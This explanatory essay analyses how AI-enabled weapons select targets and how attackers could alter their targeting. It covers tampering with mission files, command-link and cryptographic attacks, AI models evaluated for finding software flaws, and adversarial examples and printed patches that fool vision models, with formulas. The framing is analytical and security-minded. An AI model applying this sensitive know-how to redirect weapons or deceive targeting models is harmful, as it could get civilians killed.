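# Hacking AI-enabled weapons: how targeting can be altered, and why AI safety depends on cybersecurity

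## How an AI-enabled weapon chooses a target, and what hacking it means

An AI-enabled weapon is a weapon, or software that directs weapons, that uses a trained model to help find, identify, choose or attack targets. A trained model is a program that learns from examples. For example, engineers show it thousands of labelled pictures of tanks and lorries and adjust its internal numbers until it labels new pictures correctly. Armies now use such models in small attack drones, interceptors that chase other drones, and software that headquarters use to sort through possible targets. All of these run on computers, so an enemy can try to break into or deceive them.

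Hacking a weapon can mean getting into its computer and changing a program or file, sending it a false message, or altering what its sensors pick up without touching the computer. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 paper by Vignard for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, describes the hypothetical result that worries people most, in which an enemy subverts an autonomous weapon so that it attacks civilians, critical infrastructure or the force that launched it.

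### The targeting chain

The targeting chain is the series of steps in an attack: detect, identify, choose, approve, guide, strike, assess. Suppose an army launches a loitering drone, which circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. The drone has orders to attack radar trucks inside a box ten kilometres on each side. It carries a camera, a satellite navigation receiver, stored images of the terrain, a small computer, and a radio that links it to its operators unless someone jams the signal. Before launch, planners load a target profile, which describes what the weapon may attack. This profile contains the class "radar truck", the corners of the box, a start and end time, and the minimum score the drone's AI model must give an object for it to count as a match.

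The model first detects possible targets by marking the patches of each camera frame that might be vehicles. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) lists heat, movement, shape and speed among the characteristics that sensors on such weapons pick up. An operator can watch the same video, if the link is good enough, and may spot something the model has missed. To identify an object, the model then gives each patch a score for every class it has learnt, perhaps 0.93 for a radar truck and 0.05 for an ordinary lorry. The score measures how closely the patch resembles the training pictures and doesn't indicate who owns the truck. An analyst with other intelligence, such as a record of radar signals from that spot, can correct the label at this point.

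The software chooses a target mostly by comparison. It checks the label and the score against the target profile. It calculates the object's location from the drone's position and the camera's angle, then checks whether that location is inside the box and whether the time is right. If several objects pass, the software uses a ranking rule to pick one.

People have most of their influence over this step before launch, when they write the profile, and a change to one entry, the minimum score, can greatly alter what the drone might attack. Suppose the box holds 3 radar trucks and 200 other lorries, and at the chosen minimum score the model accepts 95% of the radar trucks and 1% of the other lorries. A drone that flew over everything would accept, on average, 2.85 radar trucks and 2 other lorries, so about two in five of its possible targets would be wrong. Now suppose someone changes only that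 number in the file, leaving the model as it was, so that the model accepts 5% of the other lorries. The drone would then accept an average of 10 other lorries and at most 3 radar trucks, so more than three in four of its possible targets would be wrong.

In the approval step, a person looks at the proposed target and agrees or refuses. With an autonomous weapon, nobody approves the particular target, so the decision to launch has to serve as approval. During guidance, a tracking program finds the same object in each new frame and turns its position into steering commands. An operator with a working link may still call the drone off at this stage. The strike itself leaves no time to do so, because a fuze sets off the warhead on contact or at a set distance. Afterwards somebody has to assess the result, often by sending another drone to look, and the finding is used in the next round of planning.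 A mistake in this assessment could lead an army to strike the same place twice or record a wrong hit as a success.

### Three kinds of system

Weapons differ in which of these steps they leave to people. With many drones, a person aims the munition, which then guides itself on the final approach. The Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a Ukrainian attack drone, works this way. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test flight in which a pilot flew the drone by hand, selected an old car on a dirt road, saw a red flash that confirmed the lock and let go of the stick. The drone then flew itself to the car. Its computer can take over for the last 500 metres and runs a neural network trained on hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects. Even a much more automated system can leave the choice of target to a person. Interfax-Ukraine's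 *Shahed-destroyer drones undergo combat testing in Kharkiv region* describes an interceptor system that the defence minister says automates 95% of the process, though an operator selects the incoming drone and gives the command to engage.

An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. The invented drone is an example. The International Committee of the Red Cross uses a similar definition and concludes that the user therefore does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike, as Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* explains. The US military's directive on autonomy in weapons has almost the same wording, but Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* notes that the term has no universally agreed meaning.

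Targeting support software proposes or ranks targets for people, who approve the strikes that other weapons carry out. Hindustan Times gives the example of Lavender and The Gospel, two Israeli systems that +972 Magazine and the Guardian reported on. The Israel Defense Forces reject the reports' description and call Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that software which fuses sensor feeds and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. That seems sensible for questions of security, because a false entry in a target list can kill people just as a false reading in a drone can, and whoever approves the strike may be looking at the same false entry.

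According to Hindustan Times, an autonomous weapon and a munition that a person aims can have the same airframe, camera and computer, but differ in their software and in whether a person made the final decision. An attacker who can replace that software could, in principle, turn one into the other.

### Autonomy in 2026

Until recently, a person had to steer most drones in the war in Ukraine all the way to the target. Of the nearly 2 million drones that Kyiv put on contract in 2024, only 10,000 definitely used AI guidance, and only for the last 100 to 1,000 metres, according to a count by CSIS researcher Kateryna Bondar reported in Breaking Defense (2025). In September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry said that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, according to Hindustan Times. That figure counts strikes rather than contracted drones, so it can't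 be compared directly with Bondar's. In nearly all of these cases, a person still picks the target. Two reports published in 2026 concern drones that had more autonomy.

The June report in New Scientist was based on an account by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, of a single test in 2024 near the cities of Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), ten quadcopters flew to the front with no connection to any operator and attacked whatever they found. RBC-Ukraine's *Українські дрони отримали режим "Термінатор"* reports that they had to fly three to five kilometres and that their autonomous mode came on when they arrived. There was no video of the attack, but pilots who later flew ordinary drones over the area concluded that the quadcopters had hit a truck and killed a couple of soldiers.

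All of this rests on the account of one named man, who is not a neutral witness. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) notes that he wants Ukraine to change its rules, which prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage, and that he is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones. The journal also qualifies his account with "if true". The report is reasonable evidence that someone tried such an attack, but weak evidence of how well it went.

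There is much more evidence for the July case. On 6 July a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. A New York Times investigation published on 24 August relied on Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and forensic investigators, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out their reasons for calling the drones autonomous. The drones had cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator, and none of the group of about six was transmitting. Inside them, investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers. The Russians had not encrypted the module, so investigators could read its terrain images and the code that showed what the drone had been trained to attack. They believe that operators sent the drone towards the petrol station and that the software then picked the final target, probably propane tanks.

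Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its own. Bondar called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians under fully autonomous targeting. The physical evidence about this type of drone is good, but the evidence about the drone that killed the civilians is weaker, because the newspaper's article does not show that drone's wreckage and the description of the code comes only from the Ukrainian side.

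Ukraine has run its own trials in recent months, against fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Heavy jamming is pushing armies toward AI targeting, and British defence officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose the targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026).

### Safety, security and the changed target

The Zaporizhzhia drone missed its target and struck the wall of an apartment building, and the blast killed people sheltering nearby. No report suggests that anyone had hacked it, so the case shows how safety differs from security. Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm, whatever the cause, while security is resistance to deliberate interference. A drone that hits an apartment building because it cannot steer around it is unsafe even if no enemy tampers with its software. If an enemy can redirect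 the drone, it is insecure and therefore also unsafe.

Specialists usually divide security into confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot read information without permission. The Jetson modules lacked it, so the Ukrainians learnt which objects the drones would attack. Availability means that the system works when its users need it. Jamming prevents this by drowning a radio signal in noise. Integrity means that nobody has changed the software, data or messages without permission.

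Integrity matters most for changed targets. An enemy who reads a drone's files learns its orders, and an enemy who jams its link may bring it down, but neither changes what the drone will accept as a target. A working drone attacks the wrong thing only if something in its comparison between the world and the target profile is false. The definition of integrity has a gap, however. If somebody disguises a lorry so that the model scores it as a radar truck, the drone will attack the lorry, and a check for altered files would find nothing because every file is intact.

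Interference can disable the weapon, make it miss its target, or cause it to attack something else. Noise is enough to disable a drone that depends on radio, and both armies in Ukraine jam so heavily that many such drones fail before they reach their targets. Redirecting a drone to attack something else is generally harder, because the attacker has to falsify one part of the chain while keeping the rest working, which usually takes some knowledge of the system. The easier outcomes can still cause harm. A disabled drone can fall on a house, and the three people in Zaporizhzhia were killed by a weapon that missed its target.

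### What would have to stay true

For the invented drone to hit radar trucks and nothing else, all of these conditions have to hold:

1. The radar trucks in the box belong to the enemy, and no civilian or friendly vehicle of the same type is there.
2. The target profile on the drone is the one that the commander approved, with the same class, box, times and minimum score.
3. The program and the trained model are the versions that the army tested.
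4. The training pictures had correct labels and included lorries that look like radar trucks.
5. The drone's computed position is right, so that the box in its memory lies over the intended ground.
6. The clock is right.
7. The camera delivers a true picture, and nobody has changed the look of a vehicle to mislead the model.
8. The tracking program stays on the chosen object until impact.
9. Any new order comes from the real operators, and an order to stop gets through.
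10. The steering and the fuze carry out the computer's commands and do nothing else.

A safety engineer would ask how often each condition fails by chance. If each one holds on 99 flights out of 100, independently of the others, all ten hold together on about 90 out of 100. An attacker makes this estimate unreliable by looking for the weakest condition and making it fail at a time and place of their choosing. The consequences depend on which condition fails. A wrong clock might only end the mission early, but if the computed position is wrong by several kilometres, the drone searches a neighbouring village even though its model, camera and fuze all work as designed.

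### Four kinds of access

An attacker's type of access determines which of these conditions they can affect. Someone with remote access works over a network, perhaps from another country, and might go after the headquarters computers on which planners write target profiles, or the servers that send out software updates. Someone within sight or radio range of the weapon can jam the command link, send false navigation signals or put out decoys. They can also recover a crashed drone and study it, as the Ukrainian investigators did. An insider, such as a technician who loads mission files, already has permission to work on the system and could move the corners of the box. A supplier can plant a flaw in a component, a program or a set of training pictures before the army takes delivery.

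Suppliers now play a large part in how armies build these weapons. The Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law sells its TFL-1 guidance module, which bolts on to other makers' drones, from $150, and the Russian drones ran on a consumer minicomputer that Nvidia says it does not sell in Russia. Vignard warned that commercial hardware and software may contain deliberate backdoors as well as ordinary errors, and that a single software flaw may recur in every weapon of the same class. A flaw in a common module could affect all the drones that carry it, whereas a decoy in a field affects only the drones that fly past it. Vignard also asked how operators would know that a weapon out of contact had not been compromised. A drone without a command link gives an enemy no link to jam, but its operators cannot see that it has gone wrong or call it back.

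## Breaking into the software and the command link

Much of the software in an AI-enabled weapon is conventional. The example drone, which looks for radar trucks inside a ten-kilometre box, runs an operating system, a navigation program, a radio program and a program that reads the mission file. Planners write that file on a headquarters computer, and a technician copies it to the drone before launch. An intruder who gets into any of these programs or the headquarters computer may be able to change what the drone attacks, even if the trained model still works as it did in testing.

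### From first access to a different target

Attackers usually enter a system somewhere other than the part they want to change, often through a minor part. They then expand their privileges, the permissions that decide what a user may read or alter, until they can reach the part they want. They may wait for a good moment before changing it.

In *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, lists radio and radar receivers as possible entry points into American weapons. A weapon with no internet connection can still pick up malicious code from a USB device or a disc, and some weapons share networks with logistics, personnel or contractors' systems. For the example drone, an attacker might get in through an email that a planner opens at headquarters, or through the memory stick on which the technician carries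 the mission file.

One test that GAO reviewed shows how an intruder can gain more privileges. The weapon's software limited users to the permissions for their role, but it didn't encrypt its internal messages, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's username and password and log in with them. Someone inside the drone's headquarters network could move in the same way from a supply clerk's account to the computer that holds the mission files.

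In 2015, researchers demonstrated the whole sequence on a Jeep Cherokee. They got into an internet-connected component, moved from there to the internal network that joins the car's control units, and could then shut off the engine and control the brakes.

Suppose an intruder reaches the drone's planning computer after the commander has approved the mission but before the technician copies the file. The simplest thing to change is a coordinate. Changing only the point where the drone begins its search wastes the flight, because every object the drone finds there fails the check against the box. To redirect the drone, the intruder must also change the area limit. A tenth of a degree of latitude is about 11 kilometres, so changing one digit in the latitude of each corner moves the whole box off the approved ground. Every lorry the drone accepts there is a wrong target.

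A less obvious change would move only the two northern corners. The box would grow from 100 to about 211 square kilometres and would still contain the radar trucks. If other lorries are as common in the added strip as in the original box, the drone would accept an average of 4.2 of them instead of 2, along with the same 2.85 radar trucks. About three in five of its possible targets would be wrong, up from two in five, even though the model's error rates would not have changed.

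The intruder could also edit the target profile by lowering the minimum score or replacing the class "radar truck" with "lorry". If the profile names lorries, a more accurate model makes the attack worse because it finds them more reliably.

Replacing the model file takes more work, because the substitute has to run on the drone's computer and behave normally in any check before launch. The labels can also go wrong when the model stays the same. A model outputs a row of numbers, and other programs use a separate list to match each number to a class. If that list is wrong, the drone may treat lorries as radar trucks.

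A person who approves each target could catch some of these changes if their screen shows the true data. In one test in the 2018 review, the testers took control of the operators' terminals, watched their screens in real time and could manipulate the system. An intruder with that much control over the drone's ground station might be able to hide the altered box from the person approving the target.

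### What testers found between 2012 and 2017

For its 2018 review, GAO read reports of cybersecurity tests run on selected American weapons from 2012 to 2017. Military teams with permission to attack the weapons tested them while they were still in development. The auditors also interviewed officials from nine major programmes, the military test organisations and the National Security Agency (NSA). Nearly all the major programmes that underwent operational testing in those years had flaws serious enough to threaten the weapon's mission.

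Many of the attacks were simple. One team of two people got into a weapon system in an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several weapons used commercial or open-source software with the default passwords still in place, so the testers looked them up online. One programme had fixed only 1 of the 20 flaws from an earlier assessment, and the testers used the same flaws to take control again. Officials said they had identified a solution and blamed contractor error for the failure to apply it.

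Operators often failed to notice the intrusions. One team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed even though it deliberately made its activity obvious. One weapon's software correctly flagged the intrusion, but its warning was always red, so the operators had learned to ignore it. When a team rebooted a system to imitate an attack, the operators didn't suspect one because unexplained crashes were normal.

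Multiple test teams were able to copy, change or delete data, which is the important finding for altered targeting. A team that can do this for weeks without detection could, in principle, alter a mission file and leave before the launch. However, none of the published examples describes testers redirecting a weapon, and GAO left out details that might have identified a system.

Each example also comes from a single weapon, so the examples can't show how common such flaws are, and programmes may have fixed the flaws before the weapons entered service. Some programme officials complained that the testers had more information and access than an enemy would. Test organisations and the NSA replied that the extra access helps to make up for the deadlines and tight budgets that testers face and a real enemy doesn't. One test official also said that the time a team takes to break in is a poor measure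 of security, because a determined enemy can spend months or years trying.

The tests may well have understated the problem. Most lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. The testers mainly used basic to moderate techniques, and in at least one case they could not attack a contractor's network that the weapon relied on. The review is strong evidence that serious flaws were common in new American weapons at the time, but much weaker evidence about weapons in service today.

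### More recent results

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees tests of whether American weapons work under realistic conditions. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), which covers the year to September 2025, DOT&E judged whether 12 systems could survive attack. It found that 6 could, 4 could not and 2 could in part, and gave cyber weaknesses as the main reason the other 6 fell short. Survivability also covers physical attack and other threats such as electronic warfare, so these results don't measure cybersecurity alone.

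The pass rate rose from 30% over the previous nine years (40 of 132 systems) to 50% in the latest figure, which may not reflect real progress. The latest sample has only 12 systems, and if each still had a 30% chance of passing, 6 or more would pass about one time in eight. The systems also change from year to year, and a group of simpler ones could produce the same result.

There is some better evidence of improvement. Across more than 70 assessment events during the year, many of them at military exercises, DOT&E observed that its red teams, the testers who attack as an enemy would, were finding it harder to gain and keep access to networks. The office said these teams need more resources, and it plans to study the effects of recent cuts to test staff. It also found that a weakness in one place becomes more dangerous as networks depend on one another, and that shared cloud services concentrate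 the risks of several missions.

Some of the earlier limits on testing remain. DOT&E judged the testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in 6 and inadequate in 4. The limitations it lists include networks and subsystems that cyber testers could not test. Methods for attacking AI itself are less mature. The office held three working groups during the year to review existing methods and tools for assessing systems that use machine learning.

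The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile shows how late this testing can come. Like the example drone, it flies to a set point by satellite navigation and then uses its own sensors to find a target. The US Navy began buying it under an urgent request from the Pacific Fleet, and in March 2025 it fired seven at a moving target at sea. The Navy did not test the current version for cyber weaknesses, with the programme's cooperation, until May 2025. It scheduled the final cyber test, in which the testers act as an enemy, for the last months of that year. DOT&E had too little data to assess whether the missile could survive a cyberattack.

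Late testing is common in the Pentagon's costliest programmes. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that fewer major programmes had completed their cybersecurity assessments before the relevant milestones than a year earlier. Among faster-track programmes, which are meant to finish within five years, 4 of 19 had done the recommended assessments on time or planned to, compared with 3 of 12 the year before. Two upgrades to the B-52 bomber, one of which replaces its navigation and targeting radar, will go through two important cyber tests only after production has started, when flaws are harder and more expensive to fix.

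Most programmes also lack a strategy for zero trust, a network design that verifies every user and device before granting access, even those already inside the network. Some said this was because their weapon has no network connection. Several officials made a similar argument to GAO in 2018, saying their weapons were safer than other systems because they typically had no direct internet connection. But an intruder can also enter through radios, discs and memory sticks.

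Contracts explain part of the problem, because a supplier has to deliver only what the contract requires. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) examined five programmes and found that three had signed contracts with no cybersecurity requirements. Five is too few to estimate how common this was. The review also found that programmes were doing more security testing during development than earlier ones had. It recommended that the services publish guidance on writing cybersecurity requirements into contracts, and the Army did so in 2022. In May 2026, Navy officials said they expected to finish theirs by the end of fiscal 2028.

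### Why repairs take so long

A patch is a change to software that removes a known flaw. In 2018, officials from one weapons programme told GAO that they were supposed to install patches within 21 days of release, but that fully testing a patch could take months. Testing matters more for weapons than for email systems because a faulty patch could upset the flight controls of an aircraft or missile and kill people. Weapons also have many parts that depend on one another, so a change to one program can cause a fault in another.

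Distance adds to the delay, since some weapons receive new software only when they return to a particular base. Makers of commercial software usually announce their patches, so attackers can learn where the flaw was. A weapon that uses the same software may stay in service with that flaw for months.

A trained model makes the testing harder. An update to the operating system or the chip's own software can slightly change the model's scores or the time it takes to produce them. If the example drone accepts only objects that score above a fixed minimum, engineers would want to repeat at least some of the recognition tests after an update, even one that had nothing to do with recognising trucks.

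Cheap drones avoid some of these delays. A unit near the front can load new software on a workbench, and a drone that flies once needs no long maintenance plan. But a drone in a warehouse keeps its factory software. Quick updates also create a risk. If an army can send new code to a thousand drones in one evening, an intruder who controls the update server might be able to do the same.

### AI that finds the flaws

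These delays matter more as flaws become easier to find. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into by itself. One range, The Last Ones, is a corporate network that takes 32 steps to overcome. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing an average of 22 steps.

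Such a network is easier to attack than a well-defended real one. AISI has noted that its ranges lack active defenders and security tools, and that a model faces no penalty for setting off alarms. Staff at a real headquarters might notice the intrusion, although the operators in the 2018 review often did not.

A weapon also differs from a company network, so tests on real products are more relevant in one respect. The security company Irregular tested whether AI models could find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved any challenge at the highest level.

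Before the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had a Critical level of cyber ability, as the company defines it. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI was still testing the model and had only preliminary evaluations, so its statement is a warning and does not prove that the model can do this.

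An army that captures an enemy drone usually lacks its source code and has to reverse engineer the program, which means working out how it functions from the finished version. In April, the UK institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed one such task in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, Digital Today reported. A human expert might take about 12 hours, or roughly 70 times as long. Savings on that scale would let an army examine far more of the enemy equipment it recovers, though one task is not a general measure of speed.

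These abilities have also improved faster than weapons programmes can respond. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports a February 2026 estimate by the UK institute that the length of cyber task leading models can complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. Newer models then exceeded that trend. Even at the earlier rate, if a programme took five months to test a patch, attackers' tools would be able to handle tasks about twice as long by the time it was released.

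The strongest models come with safeguards against misuse, but anyone can download and modify models with public weights. In tests during 2025, AISI found that these models trailed the leading ones by 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks, and it later measured a smaller gap. That later measurement came before the large jumps of spring 2026, so the gap may have changed since. In August, more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that only months were left to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some signatories sell AI models or defences against such attacks, but the test results support their general point.

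AI makes it easier for an attacker who wants to change a weapon's target to search code for flaws and write programs that exploit them. The attacker may still need to obtain a copy of the weapon's software, put a transmitter within radio range or carry a memory stick into a guarded building. Headquarters computers and suppliers' networks are therefore likely to be at greater risk from AI-assisted attacks than a drone already in the air, because they resemble the company networks that AI models have successfully attacked.

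Defenders can use the same models and have the advantage of owning the source code. AI could also ease the shortage of testers' time that limited the Pentagon's assessments. But an attacker can use a flaw as soon as it is found, while finding one doesn't protect an army until it installs the repair. An army that takes months to patch its weapons would therefore gain less from AI than its enemies would, even if both sides had the same model.

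### How a command link keeps strangers out

A secure command link combines encryption with authentication. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Authentication lets the receiver check that the message came from someone with the key and that nobody has changed it on the way.

Suppose the example drone and its ground station load the same secret key before launch. When an operator sends the order to stop, the ground station attaches a counter, say 118, and encrypts them together. It then uses the key to calculate a short tag from the encrypted message and sends both. The drone calculates its own tag from the message and ignores the message if the two tags differ. It also checks that the counter is higher than the last one it accepted, because an enemy might record an order and replay it later.

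If the tag is 128 bits long, a random guess has one chance in 2<sup>128</sup> of being right, or about one in 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>. Encryption without a tag protects much less well against tampering. With some ciphers, an enemy can change one bit of the decoded order by changing the same bit of the encrypted message, without being able to read it. If that bit were part of a coordinate, the drone would receive a false location.

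Even a perfect cipher leaves other ways to interfere. Jamming still works, because the drone can't check a message it never receives. An intruder who controls the ground station can send false orders with valid tags, since the tag shows only that the sender had the key. The program that handles incoming radio messages may also contain a flaw that an enemy can trigger before the drone checks the tag, unless engineers have proved the code correct. There is little public evidence about how often such attacks succeed against military links. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E and the Air Force ran events on the weaknesses of transponders and tactical data links, the radio networks through which military units exchange data. DOT&E's annual report gives no results from those events.

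### New attacks on cryptography

AI has also begun to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms, the mathematical methods that keep data private and show who sent it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that the company's researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for signing data, designed to resist future quantum computers. The other improved on earlier attacks against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. Neither attack affected any system in use.

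A cryptographic weakness can be anything from a small reduction in an attacker's work to a complete break, and these two results show part of that range. The attack on HAWK recovers a key from a weaker version of the scheme within a few hours, and anyone can check it by running the code. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*, the attack on AES reduces the work needed against a version that scrambles data in seven rounds, while the full cipher with the same key length uses ten.

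How a new attack affects a command link depends on the algorithms the link uses. In the example above, both ends loaded a shared key before launch. Such a link needs a cipher, which might be AES, and a method for calculating tags. An attack on the full version of either might let an enemy read or forge orders, but the July result does not break the full version of AES.

Other links use public-key cryptography, which lets two parties agree on a secret key over an open channel. Its security relies on mathematical problems that are believed to be too hard to solve quickly. A weakness in a public-key algorithm could expose those links' keys, but it would not help an enemy against a link with a pre-loaded key.

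Time limits also protect the command link, because an enemy who wants to forge an order has to recover the key while the drone is still in the air. An attack that takes a week of computing would be too slow for this, but it could still reveal old target profiles and routes from recorded messages. Software updates may be at greater risk. Many systems accept an update only if it carries a digital signature, a public-key method for showing who made it. An enemy who could forge that signature would not have to do it during a flight, and the false software would stay on every drone that installed it.

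So the July results give no reason to think that anybody can take over a weapon through its command link, but they are a reason for armies to find out which algorithms their links, ground stations and update systems use, and to plan how to replace any that a stronger attack breaks. Users of public-key cryptography are already moving from older algorithms such as RSA to post-quantum ones. In July the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), called this the best possible time for AI to become good at breaking ciphers, because so many new standards are still under examination. The timing is less reassuring for weapons with old cryptography built into their hardware, because replacing it may have to wait for the next overhaul.

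### Whether a weapon without a link is safer

Some drones now fly without a command link, as the Molniya drones at Zaporizhzhia did. This seems to make them harder to hijack, because an enemy has no link to send forged orders through, no key to steal and no radio flaw to exploit.

Removing a drone's radio link prevents attacks through that link, but everything the drone needs to choose a target is loaded before takeoff, including the software, the model, the map and the target profile. An intruder who alters the area limit on the planning computer succeeds whether or not the drone has a radio. Most drones without a radio link also still receive satellite navigation signals, which an enemy can spoof. And without the link, the operators cannot recall or correct the drone if they discover the altered file ten minutes after launch or see a bus enter the permitted area.

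Three probabilities determine whether a command link makes a wrong attack more or less likely. Let *e* be the chance that a drone heads for a wrong target because of an altered file, a false signal or an ordinary mistake. Let *c* be the chance that an operator with a link notices in time and stops it, and let *h* be the chance that an enemy uses the link to redirect the drone. The chance of a wrong attack is *e* without a link and roughly *h* + *e*(1 − *c*) with one, so the link makes a wrong attack less likely if *h* is smaller than *e* × *c*.

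Suppose a drone heads for a wrong target on 2% of flights and an operator would stop half of those attacks. The command link makes the drone safer as long as an enemy hijacks fewer than 1% of flights. If jamming lets the operator stop only a tenth of the wrong attacks, that limit falls to 0.2%. These numbers are invented, and no army has published real ones. But a link might make the same drone safer in a quiet area and more dangerous where jamming is heavy and the enemy is skilled at breaking into radios.

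How long a drone flies without a link also matters. The Lupynis drone can guide itself for the last 500 metres after a pilot has chosen the target, which takes about 17 seconds at 30 metres per second. An enemy has 17 fewer seconds to hijack it, but the pilot can't intervene during that time either. If a drone searches alone for an hour, the pilot can't intervene for the whole hour, even if civilians arrive or the enemy leaves.

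The risk also depends on which orders the link carries. A forged message could send the example drone to a village if the drone accepts new coordinates in flight. If it accepts only an order to stop, a forged message can do little more than waste the flight, and the operators can still call off an attack when the signal gets through.

Finally, the calculation treats each flight separately, but one altered mission file may affect many drones. If a technician copies it to fifty drones, all fifty have the wrong box. With working links, the operators might notice the first drone turning towards the wrong place and recall the other forty-nine. Without links, they could stop only the drones that had not yet taken off.

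## Deceiving the sensors

An enemy who can't break into a weapon may still be able to change what it senses. They can paint a vehicle, set up metal reflectors in a field, hold up a sign or transmit false navigation signals. The example drone would then follow its orders correctly, but based on a false picture or position.

### How a small change misleads a model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a trained model misread it. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) reproduces a well-known case from 2013, in which researchers added a faint pattern of noise to a photograph of a school bus. A person still sees a bus, but the model labels the picture an ostrich.

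An attacker can find such a pattern by solving a maximisation problem:

maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*), with |*δ<sub>i</sub>*| ≤ *ε* for every pixel *i*

Here *x* is the original picture, written as a list of pixel brightnesses, and *δ* (delta) is the list of changes, with *δ<sub>i</sub>* the change to pixel *i*. The vertical bars give the size of a change, regardless of whether the pixel gets lighter or darker. The limit *ε* (epsilon) keeps each change too small for a person to notice. The model is *f*, so *f*(*x* + *δ*) is the set of scores it gives the altered picture, and *y* is the correct label. The loss, *L*, is a number that grows as the scores move away from that label. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, while the attacker adjusts only the picture, to increase it.

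Any wrong answer satisfies this formula. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label, *t*, uses the targeted form:

minimise *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *t*), with the same limit on *δ*

The loss now measures how far the model's output is from *t*, the label the attacker wants, so reducing the loss pushes the model towards *t*. For the example drone, *x* might be a picture of an ordinary lorry and *t* the class "radar truck".

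One simple method for the first problem, the fast gradient sign method, calculates for each pixel whether the loss would rise or fall if that pixel became slightly brighter. It then changes every pixel's brightness by the full *ε* in the direction that raises the loss. In symbols, *δ<sub>i</sub>* = *ε* × sign(∂*L*/∂*x<sub>i</sub>*), where ∂*L*/∂*x<sub>i</sub>* is the rate at which the loss changes with the brightness of pixel *i*, and "sign" keeps only the plus or minus.

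Changes this small can matter because there are so many of them. *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that neural networks often behave almost linearly when their inputs have many dimensions, so small effects add up. Suppose a simple model takes 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1, multiplies each by a weight of either +0.02 or −0.02, and adds the results to get a score for "radar truck". If an attacker brightens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and darkens every pixel with a negative weight by 0.01, the score rises by 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 2. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.02, a hundredth as much.

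The attacker needs a copy of the model to calculate these directions exactly. Researchers call this white-box access. An attacker with black-box access can only submit pictures and see the model's answers, or design the attack on a similar model and hope it also works on the target. Armies can sometimes get closer to white-box access by recovering wreckage, such as that of the Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia, whose computers were unencrypted.

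### From pixels to printed patches

Both formulas assume that the attacker can change every pixel after the camera has taken the picture. Someone standing in a field can change only the scene. They no longer need a size limit, since a patch may be as garish as they like, but it covers only part of the view and has to work in pictures they have never seen. The targeted problem becomes:

minimise *E*[*L*(*f*(*A*(*x*, *T*(*p*))), *t*)] over all printable patches *p*

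*T* is a random transformation that tilts, turns, shrinks or darkens the patch, as a camera and the weather might. *A* pastes the transformed patch into a picture *x*, and *E* is the average over many pictures and transformations. An attacker who wants to hide an object maximises the average loss on the correct label instead. This method is called expectation over transformation.

*Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) describes an adversarial pattern for a whole vehicle, designed from 20,000 images. Its simulated test covered 1,440 viewing directions, combining eight camera elevations, from ground level to 60 degrees, with a full circle in two-degree steps.

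Printers and cameras also limit the attacker. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours to find which ones their printer could reproduce, then designed a roof patch from that range. In their simulation, each camera pixel covered 5.6 centimetres of ground, so a patch two metres wide was only about 36 pixels across. The design was 256 dots wide, so about seven dots along its width blurred into each pixel.

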